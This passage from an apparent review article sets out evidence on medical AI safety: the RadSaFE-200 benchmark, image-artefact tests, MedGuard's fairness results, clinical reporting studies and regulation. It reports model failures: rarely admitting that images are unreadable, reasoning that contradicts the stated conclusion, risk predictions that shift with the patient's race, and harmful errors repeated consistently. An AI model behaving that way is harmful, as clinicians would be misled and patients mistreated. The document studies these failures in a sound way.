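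*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RadSaFE-200, a text-only benchmark built on this principle. It has 200 multiple-choice radiology questions with 865 answer options. Before any model was tested, a radiologist labelled an option "high-risk" if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. A third of the options got that label. A wrong answer counts as a high-risk error only if the model chose a high-risk option.

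The accompanying method, SaFE-Scale, keeps the questions fixed and varies what the model receives with them. Wind and colleagues tested 34 open models, ranging from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, under six conditions. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
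| As much retrieved text as it could take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 41% |
| Text from one search of Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| A report from a multi-step search of the same site | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |
| A radiologist's explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| The radiologist's explanation alone | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |

Filling the context with text raised accuracy by only half a point and made the models take 50% longer to answer. The explanations helped far more, but the radiologist wrote them knowing the right answers, so no hospital could supply them. Wind and colleagues therefore treat the condition with explanations as an upper limit.

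They conclude that safety did not track accuracy. Their averages support a weaker claim, since high-risk errors fell with every rise in accuracy except one. In that case, the multi-step search was 2.1 points more accurate than the single search, but its high-risk error rate was 0.7 points higher, a difference of between one and two questions out of 200. The multi-step search also raised the rate of harmful errors that a model consistently repeated when asked again, from 5.7% to 8.0%. This increase is more worrying, because a doctor who asks twice and gets the same answer will tend to trust it.

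Accuracy was a poorer guide to particular systems. When three mid-sized models voted on each answer, they got 86.5% right and made high-risk errors on 4.5% of the questions. Three much larger models got 85.5% right and made high-risk errors on 7.5%. The larger models made only two more mistakes in total, but 15 of their mistakes were high-risk, compared with nine for the smaller models. With so few errors, the difference could be due to chance, but accuracy scores alone would not have shown it.

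The study provides limited evidence about how model size affects high-risk errors. What the models received accounted for 45% of the variation in these errors, and model family, such as Llama or Qwen, accounted for 8%. Families contain both small and large models, so the 8% doesn't measure the effect of size. The unexplained 43% includes differences between models of the same family.

Using more computation to answer each question helped little. Wind and colleagues had eight models answer the questions repeatedly, usually 20 times, and took the most common answer. When the models had no supporting text, this raised accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0% and lowered high-risk errors from 9.4% to 9.1%. Inconsistent answers did not reliably signal high-risk errors either. On a scale where 100 means every repeat agreed, the 34 models averaged 94.9 on correct answers and 87.8 on high-risk errors.

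The harmful mistakes clustered on certain questions. On 15 questions, more than half of the models made a high-risk error, and on two of those, all 34 models were wrong. A hospital could test every new model on a set of cases like these.

The method's main weakness is the labelling. A second radiologist, who had not seen the first one's labels, disagreed 40% of the time about whether an option was high-risk. A rate such as 12.0% therefore depends heavily on who judges which options are high-risk, and a test of whether a model is safe enough would need a panel to make those judgements. Wind and colleagues also warn against applying their rates to models that read images, which can misread the scan as well as reason badly about it.

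### Poor images and unequal treatment

Most benchmarks use clean images, but patient movement and machine noise can degrade images in the clinic. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) took 200 images each of brain MRI, retinal scans and chest X-rays, half of them healthy. They added five kinds of defect: noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping and rotation. Images with weak defects were still readable, but those with strong defects were meant to be unreadable, so the right response was to report the poor quality.

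Even on the original images, the models averaged only 60% to 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Weak defects caused relative drops in accuracy of about 3% on MRI, 9% on retinal scans and 10% on X-rays. The models flagged only 12% to 19% of the images with strong defects. That average is slightly unfair to the models because it includes rotated images, which a radiologist could turn the right way up. Still, the models seldom admitted that the evidence was insufficient, which is one of the seven grounded behaviours.

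On real photographs of the retina with mild defects, MedGemma's accuracy fell by 41% and its specificity, the share of healthy eyes it correctly called healthy, fell by 77.5%, the largest drops of any model. But it flagged 78% of unreadable photographs, more than any other model did. On chest X-rays, its written reasoning contradicted its conclusion in 20% of cases, and in 43% when the film showed slight motion. Cheng and colleagues did not test Gemma 3, so it is unknown which of these behaviours came from medical tuning.

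The models are now old, but two of the findings concern how hospitals install and update any model. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of brain scans badly distorted by motion when it could answer in ordinary prose, but only 5.1% when the prompt demanded a fixed format. Hospital software often needs a fixed format, so the format should include a way to report that an image is unreadable. The October version was also worse at this task than the June 2024 version it replaced, which had flagged 82.5% of these scans.

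A test of a model's behaviour has to vary the patient as well as the image. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a set of 1,000 written questions on fairness, privacy, truthfulness, resistance to manipulation, and tolerance of everyday language and misspellings. Aidong Zhang of the University of Virginia and her co-authors tested 16 language models on it, some of them medical, and published the results in *Communications Medicine*. The models consistently did better on ordinary medical knowledge than on MedGuard. Five medical professionals answered 200 of the questions and did better than the four models they were compared with. Instructing the models to behave safely produced small and inconsistent improvements.

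The models scored lowest on racial equity, averaging 0.11, and none exceeded 0.5. Each model was given the same case several times, with only the patient's race, ethnicity or sex changed, and asked to predict the risk of death or the cost of care. It passed only if its prediction stayed the same. This rule may be too strict for sex, which can legitimately affect the risk of death. Even a correct prediction of cost could do harm if a hospital used it to decide who needs help, because a group with poor access to care may cost less to treat.

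Safety scores from different tests are not interchangeable. On its own set of questions, *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) reported a top safety score of 0.912 and found that medical models did better than general ones. A developer could cite a result like this while a critic cited MedGuard, and both would be quoting the numbers correctly.

### Studies with working doctors

The only way to find out whether a model helps doctors is to watch them use it. Good performance when the model is tested alone doesn't guarantee that it will help them, and even a mediocre model may save them time.

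The largest of the recent studies took place in a 12-hospital system affiliated with Northwestern University. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, gave radiologists a model that drafted a report within seconds of an X-ray. They compared 11,980 reports written with a draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they began using the model. Average writing time fell 15.5%, from 189 seconds to 160. Other radiologists, who did not know which reports had been written with a draft, found no difference in accuracy in a sample of 800.

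The study was not randomised. Radiologists could choose whether to open a draft, so they may have used drafts more on straightforward films. They typically made about three word changes for every ten words in chest drafts, and six for every ten in drafts on other parts of the body.

Huang and colleagues also had the system look for unexpected cases of pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. It found 24 of the 33 cases among 97,651 X-rays. It typically produced a flag 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists typically took 24.5 minutes to alert the patient's doctors. Because the system ran in the background without alerting doctors, the study doesn't show whether earlier warnings would have helped patients.

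In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Janus-Pro-CXR in use at three Chinese hospitals. The model is a version of DeepSeek's general model Janus-Pro, trained further on chest X-rays. Two junior radiologists reported on each of 296 patients, one starting from the model's draft and one working alone, and a senior radiologist then finalised the report. Using the draft cut the average reporting time from 148 seconds to 121 and raised the average quality score from 4.12 to 4.36. The drafts still needed a radiologist's revision. A majority of the expert judges preferred the model's unedited report to the junior radiologist's for only 30% of patients, compared with 54% after a radiologist had revised it.

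Bai and colleagues compared the tuned model, Janus-Pro-CXR, with its starting model, Janus-Pro, but only on 300 stored X-rays. Experts rated the quality of Janus-Pro-CXR's reports at 3.22 on average, compared with 1.57 for Janus-Pro and 1.70 for GPT-4o. Tuning probably accounts for much of this gap, but not necessarily all of it. The tuned system also receives findings from a separate diagnostic model, it had trained on reports from the same group of hospitals, and the judges could easily recognise the two general models by their style.

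The study with the strongest design is the trial of EyeFM, a model that combines several types of eye image with a language model. *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology* (2026) describes it as a randomised trial that Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2025. The Danish medical journal Ugeskrift for Læger reports that it was double-blind and had 668 participants. According to *Multimodal natural language processing in ophthalmology*, the participants came from a high-risk population and the target conditions included diabetic eye disease and glaucoma. Doctors using EyeFM correctly diagnosed 92.2% of patients, compared with 75.4% for doctors without it, according to AlphaGalileo's *Ophthalmic Foundation Models*. The doctors using EyeFM also wrote their reports about a minute faster.

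That is good evidence that EyeFM helps doctors diagnose eye disease in patients like these, but it doesn't show whether medical tuning helps, because the other group had no model. The same is true of *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), in which help from a retinal model called ReVision improved the accuracy of 33 ophthalmologists by 14.8%. ReVision's developers say that randomised trials are still essential to find out whether patients benefit.

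None of these studies gave one group of doctors a tuned model and another group its starting model. Adding a third group that uses the starting model would be fairly simple, since that model already exists, and it would show whether the tuning was worth its risks. Researchers could also choose patients for whom a better test provides the answer. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used emergency patients who had a CT scan on the same day as their X-ray. But all five of its models were medical, so it can't isolate the effect of tuning either.

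Rare harms are harder to measure because they require large trials. If a model caused no serious harm in 296 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious errors from 2% to 1%, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group. Trials with a few hundred patients can show that doctors work faster or diagnose better on average, but a hospital has to keep recording rare harms after it installs the model.

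### What regulators require

American and European medical device rules both depend on the manufacturer's intended use for a product. A general chatbot, or a model released for developers to build on, may therefore reach the public without being assessed as a medical device. If a company sells software to analyse patients' scans for diagnosis, these rules apply whether or not the underlying model has had medical fine-tuning.

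In the United States, the usual route is a 510(k) submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The manufacturer must show that its product is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market, which doesn't normally require a randomised trial. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced 510(k) clearance for a chest X-ray tool built on a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks), according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The tool detects suspected abnormalities and marks where they are.

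Software that writes the report can make more kinds of error, since it can invent a finding or leave one out. Aidoc's First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports, received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation in 2026 (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai says that a similar product of its own received it too (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation gives a company more contact with the FDA and a faster review. It does not permit the company to sell the software, and a hospital should not take it as evidence that the software is safe.

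Retuning a cleared product requires a new submission to the FDA if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The evidence on lost refusals and altered judgement suggests that even a modest tuning run could. Since a 2022 change in the law, manufacturers have been able to ask for approval of future changes in advance. They must submit a plan that describes the changes, how they will test each one, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, manufacturers can release updates that stay within it without applying again.

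The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires most diagnostic software to be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority. Manufacturers must report substantial changes to that body, which decides whether to assess the product again. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds requirements for such software in areas such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy, although the European Commission has since proposed reducing the overlap between the two laws.

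Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned for the change in the original assessment. Anyone other than the provider who makes such a modification takes on the provider's legal duties. A European hospital that fine-tunes a purchased model on its own records could therefore become legally responsible for it.

Approving updates in advance protects patients only as well as the tests in the plan do. Suppose a company has clearance for Model B, which missed five pneumonias in 1,000 films, and its plan allows any update that raises accuracy. The company could retune Model B into Model A without a new review. Accuracy would rise from 92% to 95%, but 25 more patients with pneumonia would go home undiagnosed. A plan that also limited missed cases would block this update. To catch the other failures that tuning can cause, the company would have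 to retest how every new version handles harmful requests and unreadable images, and whether it treats patients equally.
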